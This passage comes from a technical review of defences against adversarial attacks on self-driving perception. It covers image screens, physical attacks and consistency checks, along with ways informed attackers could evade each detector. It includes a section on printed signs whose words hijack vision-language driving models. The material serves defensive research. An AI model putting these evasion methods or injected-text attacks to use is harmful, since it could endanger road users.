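With κ = 0.5, a frame with p = 0.01 multiplies M by 5, one with p = 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one with p = 1 halves it. Three frames with p = 0.01 raise M 125-fold. The reasoning assumes the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Video frames are not exchangeable, and driving through a tunnel can raise M as if each frame were new evidence.

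Cai and Koutsoukos tested their detection method in the CARLA simulator by adding rain that caused a braking system to misjudge distances and collide. The method detected the change in less than a second, with very few false alarms. It also detected painted lines on the road that steer an end-to-end driving model off course. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020) applied a related method to fast gradient sign attacks on a simulated braking system and also detected them with a short delay.

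The rain test counts an alarm as a success, but the same alarm would be an error for a detector meant to report attacks and let the vehicle drive through ordinary rain. The rain and painted-line tests also used different driving systems. Neither study scores clear, rainy and attacked versions of the same drive at one threshold, which a direct comparison would require.

In a hypothetical example, a late-component screen's score averages 1.00 in clear weather with a standard deviation of 0.06, so a threshold of 1.14 flags 1% of frames. On a rainy night, sensor noise raises the average to 1.30 and the standard deviation to 0.10, and the same threshold flags about 95% of frames. An engineer would have to raise the threshold to 1.53 to get back to 1%.

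The higher threshold lets an attacker use a larger perturbation on clear days without detection. An evenly spread perturbation of size ε raises this score by roughly (ε/σ)², where σ is the clear-weather noise. With the threshold at 1.14, the average attacked frame sets off the alarm once ε reaches 0.37σ. With the threshold at 1.53, ε must reach 0.73σ, about twice as much. SelfOracle has a similar trade-off in predicting crashes. Changing its setting from 5% to 1% cut false alarms in changed weather or light from 11.9% to 5.2%, but also cut the share of crashes and road departures it predicted from 77% to 56%.

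Keeping the clear-weather threshold in all conditions does not solve the problem either. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one calibration method for object detectors reuses thresholds from normal data in changed conditions without any guarantee. A vehicle could instead hold separate thresholds for clear weather, rain and night, and switch between them using a rain sensor and a clock. Choosing the threshold from the camera image would be riskier, because an attacker could make a frame look rainy to get the looser threshold. Even with a reliable rain sensor, an attacker can get the looser threshold by waiting for rain.

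## Physical trials and vehicles on the road

A digital attack changes an image's pixel values directly, but a physical attack must first pass through air, glass, a sensor and processing software. Each step can weaken the attack or change its form. The steps also change what a screen measures. The clothing videos used to test the wavelet mask had gone through all of these steps, but the altered images in most other tests of simple statistics had not.

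### How the camera changes a pattern

The scale of a pattern in the image depends on its distance from the camera. A square w metres wide, seen from d metres away, is f·w/d pixels wide in the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,600 and an attacker covers a 75-centimetre sign with 2.5-centimetre squares. The last column treats the whole sign as one square.

| Distance | Width of sign | Width of one square | Share of a 1,920-by-1,080 frame |
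| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 m | 30 pixels | 1 pixel | 0.04% |
| 20 m | 60 pixels | 2 pixels | 0.17% |
| 8 m | 150 pixels | 5 pixels | 1.1% |

Beyond 40 metres, the pattern's squares start to blend together. As the car approaches, the pattern moves from high to middle frequencies, so a screen that monitors one frequency band would detect it during only part of the approach.

If the light on a surface halves and the camera doesn't compensate, every brightness difference halves too, and the variance of the Laplacian falls to a quarter. Most cameras do compensate, but this adds noise.

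The lens removes fine detail. A bell-shaped blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves 73% of a wave that repeats every eight pixels, but less than 1% of one that repeats every two. Normal scenes pass through the same lens, so whitening partly corrects for this. Let h be the share of a component that the lens lets through, a the strength of the attacker's pattern, λ the variance of normal scenes before the lens, and σ² the sensor noise. The whitened coefficient of a physical pattern is then

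w = h·a / √(h²λ + σ²).

With λ = 4 and σ = 1, a physical perturbation of strength a = 10 has a coefficient w of 4.5 through a perfect lens (h = 1), but only about 1, an ordinary value, when h = 0.1. A digital perturbation of the same strength enters after the lens, so a is not multiplied by h, and its coefficient at h = 0.1 is 9.8. A soft lens therefore makes digital attacks easier to detect in the late components and physical attacks harder to detect there.

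After the lens, the sensor adds noise at all frequencies. Software then fills in the two colours that each pixel did not record, which smooths fine colour detail. Denoising and compression also remove weak detail, while sharpening strengthens edges. The screen's baseline already includes these effects if its normal images come from the same camera with the same settings. But a software update that changes the sharpening could shift every score.

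These effects on a screen are inferences from the formulas. The physical studies mostly measured how often an attack worked or how much it changed the image's brightness, and did not measure how frequency content changed as it passed through the camera.

Attackers can also tamper with the lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) discusses camera stickers and added optics, which leave a consistent artefact in the captured image. A screen calibrated before the tampering might flag every frame, but recalibrating it afterwards would make the artefact part of the baseline.

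### Counting shapes on infrared-lit signs

One physical study tested a simple image statistic on real recordings. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) printed small squares on transparent film and used an infrared lamp to project the pattern onto traffic signs. People can't see this light, but many car cameras can, because they have no infrared filter, which would reduce their sensitivity in the dark. The equipment costs less than 50 US dollars.

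The lamp brightens the sign except where a printed square blocks its light. Zimmer and colleagues model each colour channel c of the lit area as

lit value = normal value + ρ_c × normal red value,

where ρ_c shrinks as daylight gets stronger. If the normal red value is 120, then ρ = 0.5 produces a step of 60 in the red channel at the edge of each square, while ρ = 0.1 produces a step of 12 and 25 times less variance. The attack weakens along with the signal that a screen could detect. In simulation, Zimmer and colleagues turned 96.1% of higher speed limits into the lowest one at 10 lux, a very dim scene, but only 41% at 4,000 lux. Their 12-watt lamp worked outdoors at up to 1,100 lux, and direct sunlight is many times brighter.

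The attack was also designed to avoid fine detail. For the physical trials, the squares were 14 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 pixel image, so that a camera could resolve them. The search for a pattern also averaged over motion blur and changes in viewing angle, brightness and alignment. A detector that monitors the finest components would register mainly the edges of the squares.

Zimmer and colleagues made ten patterns for each of five tasks, such as turning a stop sign into a speed limit or hiding a sign. With a stationary camera, every pattern worked indoors and 80% to 100% worked outdoors, depending on the task. In footage taken from a car driving past at 30 kilometres an hour, the attack succeeded in 84% to 98% of frames.

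Their detector uses Segment Anything, a large pre-trained network, to outline the shapes in the image of the sign, then counts them. A normal sign has few shapes and the projected squares add many, so the detector raises an alarm when the count exceeds a threshold. Zimmer and colleagues plotted ROC curves for parked and moving cameras and chose a threshold for each. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the detector's accuracy on normal images.

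| | Parked camera | Moving camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal images | 54 | 476 |
| Attacked images | 400 | 1,158 |
| Threshold (number of shapes) | 22 | 9 |
| False positive rate | 0% | 3.4% |
| Attacked images missed | 2% | 25% |
| F1 score | 99% | 85% |

The parked test produced no false alarms in 54 images, but the true rate could still be about 5%. Using two thresholds is a larger problem. A higher threshold can only reduce the number of alarms, so the parked setting of 22 would miss at least as many attacks from a moving car as the setting of 9 did, and probably many more. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that detection fell because the moving camera recorded signs from as far as 30 metres away, where they are too small to divide into shapes reliably. A threshold based on the size of the sign in the image might therefore work better than one based on whether the car is moving.

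Combining frames would help too. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car covers the last 30 metres to a sign in 3.6 seconds, or 72 frames at 20 frames a second. At the published rates, an attacked sign would trigger about 54 alarms on average and a normal sign two or three. Counting alarms over the whole approach should separate the two fairly well, even though neighbouring frames are similar. However, the missed frames probably come mostly from long range, so the count would reach its threshold late in the approach.

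All the patterns came from an attacker who did not know about the detector. An informed attacker could use fewer squares or place them side by side so they merge into larger shapes. In a digital test based on real infrared photographs, patterns of at most 16 squares fooled the classifier every time. Sixteen squares plus the sign's own few shapes could stay below a threshold of 22 shapes. It is unknown whether so few squares would also work from a moving car.

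### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two images and measuring the sideways shift between them. For cameras a distance B apart, the object's distance is

Z = f·B / shift.

With a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 12 centimetres, an object 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two images. If its surface has stripes that repeat every four pixels, shifts of 4.4 and 12.4 pixels match just as well, which correspond to distances of 19.1 and 6.8 metres.

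Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the estimated depth of real obstacles. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The researchers also tested a second commercial camera, two matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo with LiDAR.

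The University of Florida press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a study in which a checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle made part of that vehicle appear too close. In a real driving test, half a second of this attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 kilometres an hour.

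Xing, Cao and colleagues found in *DepthVanish* that simply repeating an optimised texture misled stereo models in digital images but worked poorly on a physical patch. A plain checkerboard may work better physically because a lens preserves its large areas of strong contrast, while an optimised texture may depend on finer detail. Neither study tests this explanation.

A Fourier screen should be well suited to detecting this attack, because a repeating pattern concentrates its energy in a few coefficients. Fences and railings produce the same peaks, so the screen would often raise an alarm when no attacker is present. These alarms might still be useful, because a fence that triggers the screen may also be causing the vehicle to misjudge distance. Sara Rampazzi, who led the study, told the university that such errors "can also happen naturally". Unlike most statistics that screens use, the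 peaks are closely related to the cause of the error. This is also inference, since no one appears to have published a test of a Fourier screen on these patterns.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed one that uses the similarity scores a stereo system computes when it compares possible matches to calculate depth. On a striped surface, several shifts between the two images score almost equally well, and the defence detects this and suppresses the wrong depth. For neural networks, the team modified the models to respond differently to repeated patterns. Unlike a Fourier screen, a check on similarity scores can ignore repetition that doesn't affect the match, such as horizontal stripes seen by two cameras mounted side by side.

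### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them into one high dynamic range (HDR) image, which preserves detail in both bright and dark areas. The method assumes that the light stays constant between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption with a flashlight pulsing 120 times a second, which added more light to some exposures than to others.

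The effect varied by camera. The pulses darkened 50% of frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and 34% on a Wyze security camera by at least 80%, compared with a steady light of the same measured brightness. Images from two Raspberry Pi cameras and a Kodak became brighter. On a third Raspberry Pi camera, which was not using HDR, 27% of frames darkened by at least half, so merging exposures cannot explain every change. A detector that checks the finished image would need to flag both high and low scores, with separate thresholds for each camera model.

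Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, in a parked car with the light three metres in front of the camera. In a scene with a speed-limit sign and a traffic cone, the median frame became 87% brighter overall, but in 23% of frames the area around the cone lost at least half its brightness. An average over the whole frame would show brightening even though the most important part of the image had darkened.

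The light was unusually close for a road attack. In simulation, its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it changed the output by less than about 8% even at the closest settings.

The proposed defence compares each exposure's brightness with a clean or recent reference before the camera merges the exposures, and leaves out any that deviate too far. In 756 simulated night-time cases, it found the corrupted exposure every time and rejected no clean ones. The typical brightness error in the merged image fell from 60% to 13%.

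This perfect score comes from an easy test, in which the attack always corrupted the longest of three exposures. Ordinary LED lamps also flicker, and Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes in light could cause rejections. The prototype added 109 milliseconds per image, about twice the time between frames at 20 frames a second, although the team had not optimised it. Checking exposures before merging them still has a clear advantage, because the camera can discard one and keep the rest, whereas a detector that works only on the merged image has to accept or reject the whole frame.

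### Printed instructions

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) attacks these models with printed signs whose words they treat as instructions. A search first chooses the words, then adjusts the colour, size and position of the text.

According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the attack succeeded in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM, an autonomous driving system. In one case, the words "Turn left" led the model to choose a turn across a road where pedestrians were crossing. Printed signs also worked on a real robotic vehicle more than 87% of the time, under different lighting and viewing angles. Real-world viewing conditions offer little protection against the attack, since people design printed text to be readable at a distance.

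The Decoder's account mentions no test of an image statistic, so a screen's response has to be inferred. Lettering raises the variance of the Laplacian and the wavelet details, whether it is part of an attack or on a legitimate road sign. A harmful instruction and a harmless one in the same typeface would produce nearly the same score, because none of these statistics depends on what the words mean. A low threshold would flag shop fronts, lorries and direction signs along with the attack.

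A screen might still catch some of the signs. The search for effective colours could produce combinations that are rare on roads, and a feature-based screen might flag a large block of text in an unusual place. An attacker who knew about the screen could restrict the search to ordinary sign colours, though the attack would perhaps succeed less often. Local statistics could also help find text for another component to read. Burbano and colleagues propose filters that would recognise and validate text before the vehicle acts on it.

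### How precisely can an attacker shape sound and radio waves?

Sahu and colleagues argue that an informed attacker would need very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns to evade AD², and that background noise and stray radio waves make these patterns hard to produce. They did not test this. If they are right, detectors for these two attacks are harder to evade than Carlini and Wagner's experiments suggest.

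The argument is partly convincing for acoustic attacks. An acoustic attacker controls the strength, timing and direction of the stabiliser's movement, but can't set individual pixels. The attacker would need a second attack to add a little noise and hide the loss of detail from a variance screen. However, an informed attacker could run Ji and colleagues' search for a harmful blur and keep only the blurs that pass the screen. This requires a simulation of the blur and reasonable control over volume and timing, which is much less than control over each pixel.

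Electromagnetic attackers also usually have only a few settings to control. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack by its frequency, power and duration. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) explains that the effect is strongest when the frequency matches the cable's resonance, which leaves little freedom to vary it. More power makes a successful injection more likely. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) adds that a strong signal is especially likely to override the real one in analogue circuits. An attacker can therefore choose roughly how much of the image to damage, but probably not the exact colours.

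Much finer control is possible on some hardware. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) shows a logo injected by radio into an otherwise empty image, with one symbol of the attack signal for each sample the sensor reads out. The paper argues that CCD sensors are particularly vulnerable because they move charge along a long path before measuring it. The automotive-type cameras in Zimmer and colleagues' trials used CMOS sensors, a different design, so the result doesn't transfer directly. It does show that the limit on control depends on the circuit and not on radio waves as such.

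Sahu and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for an electromagnetic attack on a CMOS camera with a detector as accurate as AD². It is much weaker for simple statistics such as the variance of the Laplacian, which missed most simulated interference even though the attacker had not tried to evade detection and so needed no precision. The argument also does not apply to attacks that use light, since a printed film costing about 10 cents gave Zimmer and colleagues control over hundreds of separate squares on a sign.

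### What the trials reveal about production vehicles

These trials were not designed to find a spectral or variance screen operating in a production vehicle, and none did. Zimmer and colleagues used only open-source models and data sets, though they reported the attack and their detector to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the chip maker OnSemi. The researchers did not report in the study whether any of these companies adopted the detector.

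The comma 3X trial comes closest to testing a system that people drive with. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked the way. Under pulsed light, it displayed neither. Domeke and colleagues could observe only the interface, so they don't attribute the missing path to any particular component. An internal check may have rejected the images, or the model may have failed to find a path.

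The Wyze camera, a home security product, reacted more clearly. It switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials of the pulsed-light attack and in none of the twenty control trials with steady or randomly flashing light. However, an ordinary dark scene is meant to trigger the same low-visibility response. In a vehicle, such a trigger could start a useful fallback without identifying the cause.

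Commercial driver-assistance systems have a simpler safeguard against brief disturbances. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, a security company's blog post, describes a minimum time that a projected image must stay visible before the vehicle reacts, which reduces false reactions to disturbances such as dirt on the lens. For a Mobileye system at 60 kilometres an hour, the post gives a minimum of about 125 milliseconds, or two metres of travel. The rule checks how long an object persists, not whether the image looks normal. The stereo attack that triggered emergency braking lasted four times as long as this minimum.

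## Comparison with consistency checks

The screens covered so far measure how unusual an image is, while a consistency check compares outputs that should agree. If an object detector reports a stop sign and a second model finds nothing in the same place, at least one of them is wrong, even if the image looks normal. A check can also compare the detector's output with the way the object moves or with the rest of the scene. The small network in *AD²* learned to detect disagreement between overlapping cameras and between successive frames, but the checks below start from the outputs of perception models.

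### Two models on one frame

Chen and colleagues, a team at the chip maker Qualcomm, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. A box and an outline match if they overlap enough and carry the same label. For an image with k matches, N_det boxes and N_seg outlines, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of k/N_det and k/N_seg, which simplifies to

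C = 2k / (N_det + N_seg).

A low score C raises the alarm. Ten boxes and eight outlines with seven matches between them give C = 0.78. If an attack adds 40 phantom boxes that match no outline, C falls to 0.24.

The team tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving footage. They aimed the 40-step, 16/255 attack described earlier at one model in each pair. The AUC was above 0.85 for every pair, above 0.95 for most, and 0.999 for the best.

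The best pairs of models had nearly the same design, which is surprising because an attack on one model then harms the other too. An attack on one Faster R-CNN cut the mean average precision (mAP) of a similar segmentation model from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two models' false detections differed in number, size and label, so few of them matched. The outputs of less similar pairs matched less well on clean images, which left a smaller gap between clean and attacked scores.

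Smaller perturbations are harder to detect, but they also do less damage. At 1/255, the Faster R-CNN's mAP was 28.4, compared with 30.2 on clean images. On ImageNet, however, perturbations of that size still caused misclassifications, and the image-based Fourier detector performed at chance.

An attack on a single object is harder to detect with this score. Suppose both models find the same 20 objects, and an attacker removes one pedestrian from one model's output. C is then 38/39, or 0.97, which is higher than the 0.91 that one of the tested pairs averaged on clean images. Chen and colleagues expect their check to catch local changes too, and it did so in their one physical trial. A printed stop sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found the sign, and the test vehicle logged an alarm. However, when a sign is the only object in view, missing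 it lowers the score from 1 to 0, which is much easier to detect than a drop from 1 to 0.97.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the check. In the table, the joint attack increases the errors of both models, and the adaptive attack also rewards agreement between the models' candidate objects.

| Attack | Object detector's mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
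| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Object detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The AUC fell as the attacker put more weight on agreement, but it was still 0.95 at a weight of 0.995. This is a good result, but the attack was fairly weak. Its objective is a weighted sum, which can favour failed attacks, as Bryniarski and colleagues showed. Its two goals also conflict, since two models that make as many errors as possible will rarely make the same ones. Chen and colleagues did not test an attack that gives both models the same target. An attacker who wants to hide one pedestrian could use the models' normal output without the pedestrian as that target, and agreement would follow automatically.

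An earlier check uses edges instead of objects. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained one network to estimate depth and to assign a class to every pixel. The outline of a car should appear at the same place in the image, the depth map and the class map. Their detector compares the edges in each pair of these and raises an alarm if the similarity of at least two pairs falls below the threshold for that pair. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught up to 100% of attacked street images, depending on the strength of the perturbation. Klingner and colleagues report that it also worked against Bryniarski and colleagues' orthogonal attack. Chen and colleagues suspect that the detector would do less well on small patches because it averages over the whole image.

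### Labels and movement

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, a system for detecting attacks that change an object's label, such as a pattern on the back of a car that makes an object detector report a person. A tracker supplies the object's box in each frame as four numbers, two for position and one each for height and width. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, predicts the object's class from these numbers alone. If the prediction differs from the object detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

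An informed attacker can try to change the label and also make the box tall and narrow, like a pedestrian's. Man and colleagues therefore gave a second version of PercepGuard two more inputs, the vehicle's own speed and its speed relative to the object. An object labelled as a person that stays just ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is almost certainly a car. The table gives the share of successful label changes that PercepGuard flagged when the attacker knew about it. The object detector's input was 416 pixels square.

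| What the attacker controls | Data | Speeds used | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch of 20 by 20 pixels | BDD100K | No | 98.7% |
| Patch of 60 by 60 pixels | BDD100K | No | 85.7% |
| Over half of the image | BDD100K | No | 42.4% |
| Patch of 60 by 60 pixels | CARLA | Yes | 99.4% |
| Over half of the image | CARLA | Yes | 96.9% |
| Patch of 60 by 60 pixels, plus LiDAR and speed sensor | CARLA | Yes | 72.7% |

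The paper's summary gives a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 5% against adaptive attacks, but these figures come from different tests. On BDD100K without speeds, PercepGuard had a false positive rate of 5% and detected 85.7% of the largest patches. In the CARLA simulator with speeds, it detected 99%, but its false positive rate was 8%. The effect of adding speeds is also uncertain, because Man and colleagues compare simulated video with speeds to real video without them.

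In the physical trials, Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch monitor on a pickup truck or projected images onto the vehicle ahead. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, or 96%, though with so few cases the true rate could be as low as about 85%. Both misses involved ordinary pictures of people, shown while the vehicles moved at 2 miles an hour, a plausible walking speed. PercepGuard caught all the optimised patches, including those from an informed attacker, but these were the smallest size, which was the easiest to catch in the digital test. Man and colleagues estimate that the largest size would need a display costing about $40,000. A printed sheet would be far cheaper, but it could not change from frame to frame as their attack does.

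PercepGuard needs about five frames. The paper converts this to 0.17 seconds by assuming 30 frames a second, but both data sets contain five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. An object moves much less in 0.17 seconds, and the study does not test whether that much movement is enough.

The false positive rate applies to tracked objects, not frames. BDD100K's tracking videos contain roughly 80 objects per 40 seconds, so a rate of 5% would mean about one false alarm every ten seconds if every object stayed in view long enough. Normal movement differs between countries, so Man and colleagues advise against training the network on American footage and using it in Britain.

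If an attacker makes a pedestrian vanish from the object detector's output, PercepGuard has no track to check. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts an object's boxes slightly to change its predicted path without changing its label. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of the 400 scenes attacked this way. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that replayed LiDAR scans would also pass PercepGuard's check, because the old movements are still plausible.

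### Lanes and road surface

A false lane line can steer a vehicle off the road even if no object appears or vanishes. Xu, Ju and Wagner, in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021), check each line from a lane detection model against the pixels beneath it. They fit a smooth curve to the line, extract the pixels on either side, and straighten them into a 128-by-40-pixel strip. A three-layer network classifies the strip as a real or fake lane. They trained the network on real lanes and on curves that start on a real lane and drift away from it.

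At a false positive rate of about 5%, the check caught 96% of fake lanes from whole-image perturbations of up to 8/255, or 90% when the attacker also targeted the check. It caught at least 98% of fake lanes from patches. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed half of the fake lanes from the whole-image attack that also targeted the check. Even 5% may be too high, because the rate applies to each lane separately. With four lanes in view and independent errors, the check would reject at least one real lane in 19% of frames.

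The adaptive attack worked in two stages because Xu and colleagues could not pass a gradient through the straightening step. The first stage created the fake lane, and the second altered its pixels to satisfy the check, without accounting for how this affected the first stage's result. When they repeated the two stages up to four times, the check's miss rate fell from 9.8% to 4.4%, almost as low as for an attacker who ignored the check. This drop suggests that the attack searched poorly, since more effort should not weaken it. A better search seems feasible because, once the attacker has chosen the fake lane's curve, straightening only rearranges pixels, which has a simple gradient. Xu and colleagues leave such an attack to future work, and it may reduce their 90% detection rate.

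A linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the strip's pixels, missed 88% to 97% of fake lanes, even when attackers made no attempt to evade the check.

### Attacks that keep the scene plausible

Context checks test whether an object belongs in its surroundings. For example, a speed-limit sign in the middle of an intersection is suspicious if intersections in the training data usually have stop signs. SCEME, a context check for Faster R-CNN, builds a list of features for each object that reflects its relations to the other objects and the background. A separate autoencoder for each class reconstructs the list, and a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. SCEME's reported AUC values are above 0.95.

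Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, attacked SCEME with a method that changes the object detector's output and the apparent context together. It finds an image that fools the object detector, works out which context features would pass the check, and then adjusts the image to produce both the false detection and those features. The table gives the share of successful attacks that passed SCEME at a false positive rate of 10%, on two sets of everyday photographs.

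| Aim of the attack | VOC, ordinary attack | VOC, informed attack | COCO, ordinary attack | COCO, informed attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change a label | 19.9% | 90.5% | 11.9% | 83.7% |
| Hide an object | 30.1% | 87.2% | 11.2% | 75.5% |
| Create an object | 43.6% | 96.4% | 19.4% | 86.1% |

Trying to pass the consistency check as well made it somewhat harder for attackers to change a label. On VOC, the share of attempts that changed a label fell from 97.0% to 88.6%, and about 80% of attempts both changed a label and passed the check. Keeping the object detector and SCEME secret helped very little, since an attacker who trained substitutes for both on different photographs passed the check just as often.

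In one example, the attack made the object detector identify a car as a television and part of the car park as a table, because a television is more plausible near a table. Keeping the detected objects consistent with each other gets harder as their number grows, and the success rate tended to fall in crowded photographs. Street scenes often contain many objects, so the attack might work less well there, but Yin and colleagues did not test driving images.

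Checks for consistency over time may have the same weakness. *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on drones that follow a target, optimises the input against several perception models at once and keeps their features aligned across simulated frames. The paper claims that this bypasses a range of checks on position and movement.

### Needs, costs and coverage

Consistency checks need more from the driving system than a screen on the raw image does. The multi-task score requires two perception models, PercepGuard requires a tracker, and the lane check requires explicit lane lines. An end-to-end model that outputs only steering and braking may provide none of these. However, consistency checks depend less directly on the camera, because a change in its software affects a comparison of labels only if it changes the models' outputs.

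Consistency checks can add little computation if the vehicle already runs the models they need. The lane check adds about 3 milliseconds per image. Chen and colleagues' system ran at 20 frames a second and its two models took up 350 megabytes, but a vehicle that already uses both would only need to add the step that matches boxes and outlines. A vehicle that has to add a second model would need much more computation than a Laplacian or a projection onto stored components requires.

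The two approaches also miss different attacks. In the driving simulation, the variance of the Laplacian and kernel PCA never identified ghost objects. The multi-task score should be better suited to detecting them, because two models are unlikely to falsely detect the same objects, but nobody appears to have tested it on this attack. The variance of the Laplacian easily detects strong blur, which the multi-task score may miss, because if both models miss a distant car, their outputs will still match.

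Researchers have tested consistency checks against informed attackers on driving data, but they have not tested the simplest spectral screens this way. Lorenz and colleagues call their Fourier detector a first proof of concept. The evidence for consistency checks is weaker in one respect, however, because Chen, Man and Xu and their colleagues all attacked their own designs, while the attacks on the PCA screen came from researchers who set out to break it. SCEME did badly when a team that included four of its designers set out to break it.

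Ranking these methods by their headline numbers would be meaningless, because an AUC of 0.999 for altered driving photographs, 96% of 45 physical attacks and 90% of fake lanes measure different things, and the attackers had different capabilities. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about published attacks on object detectors, which differ in models, data sets, measures of success and limits on the attacker. A fair comparison would run a PCA screen, a Fourier detector and a consistency check on the same driving video at the same number of false alarms per hour, with a separate adaptive attack against each.

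### Using both

No published study appears to combine a spectral screen with a consistency check, although one may exist. The closest is probably *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), which pairs a simple image operation with a check over time. It reduces the number of colour levels in each frame and treats a discrepancy as an attack only if it lasts longer than a tracker would keep a lost object. Reducing colour levels is meant to provoke a discrepancy and does not measure the image's spectrum. The tests used driving video from BDD100K and Cityscapes.

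A spectral screen could help decide which source to trust when two disagree, because a consistency check cannot always identify the wrong one. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) raises this problem for a camera and a radar, and proposes using consistency over time as further evidence. An unusual spectrum in the camera image would be another reason to rely on the radar, at least for objects that radar can detect.

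The benefit of using both detectors would depend on how their alarms are combined. If each detector flags 1% of normal frames and their errors are independent, sounding an alarm when either one flags a frame raises the false positive rate to about 2%. Requiring both to flag it lowers the rate to 0.01%, but an attacker then needs to evade only one of them.
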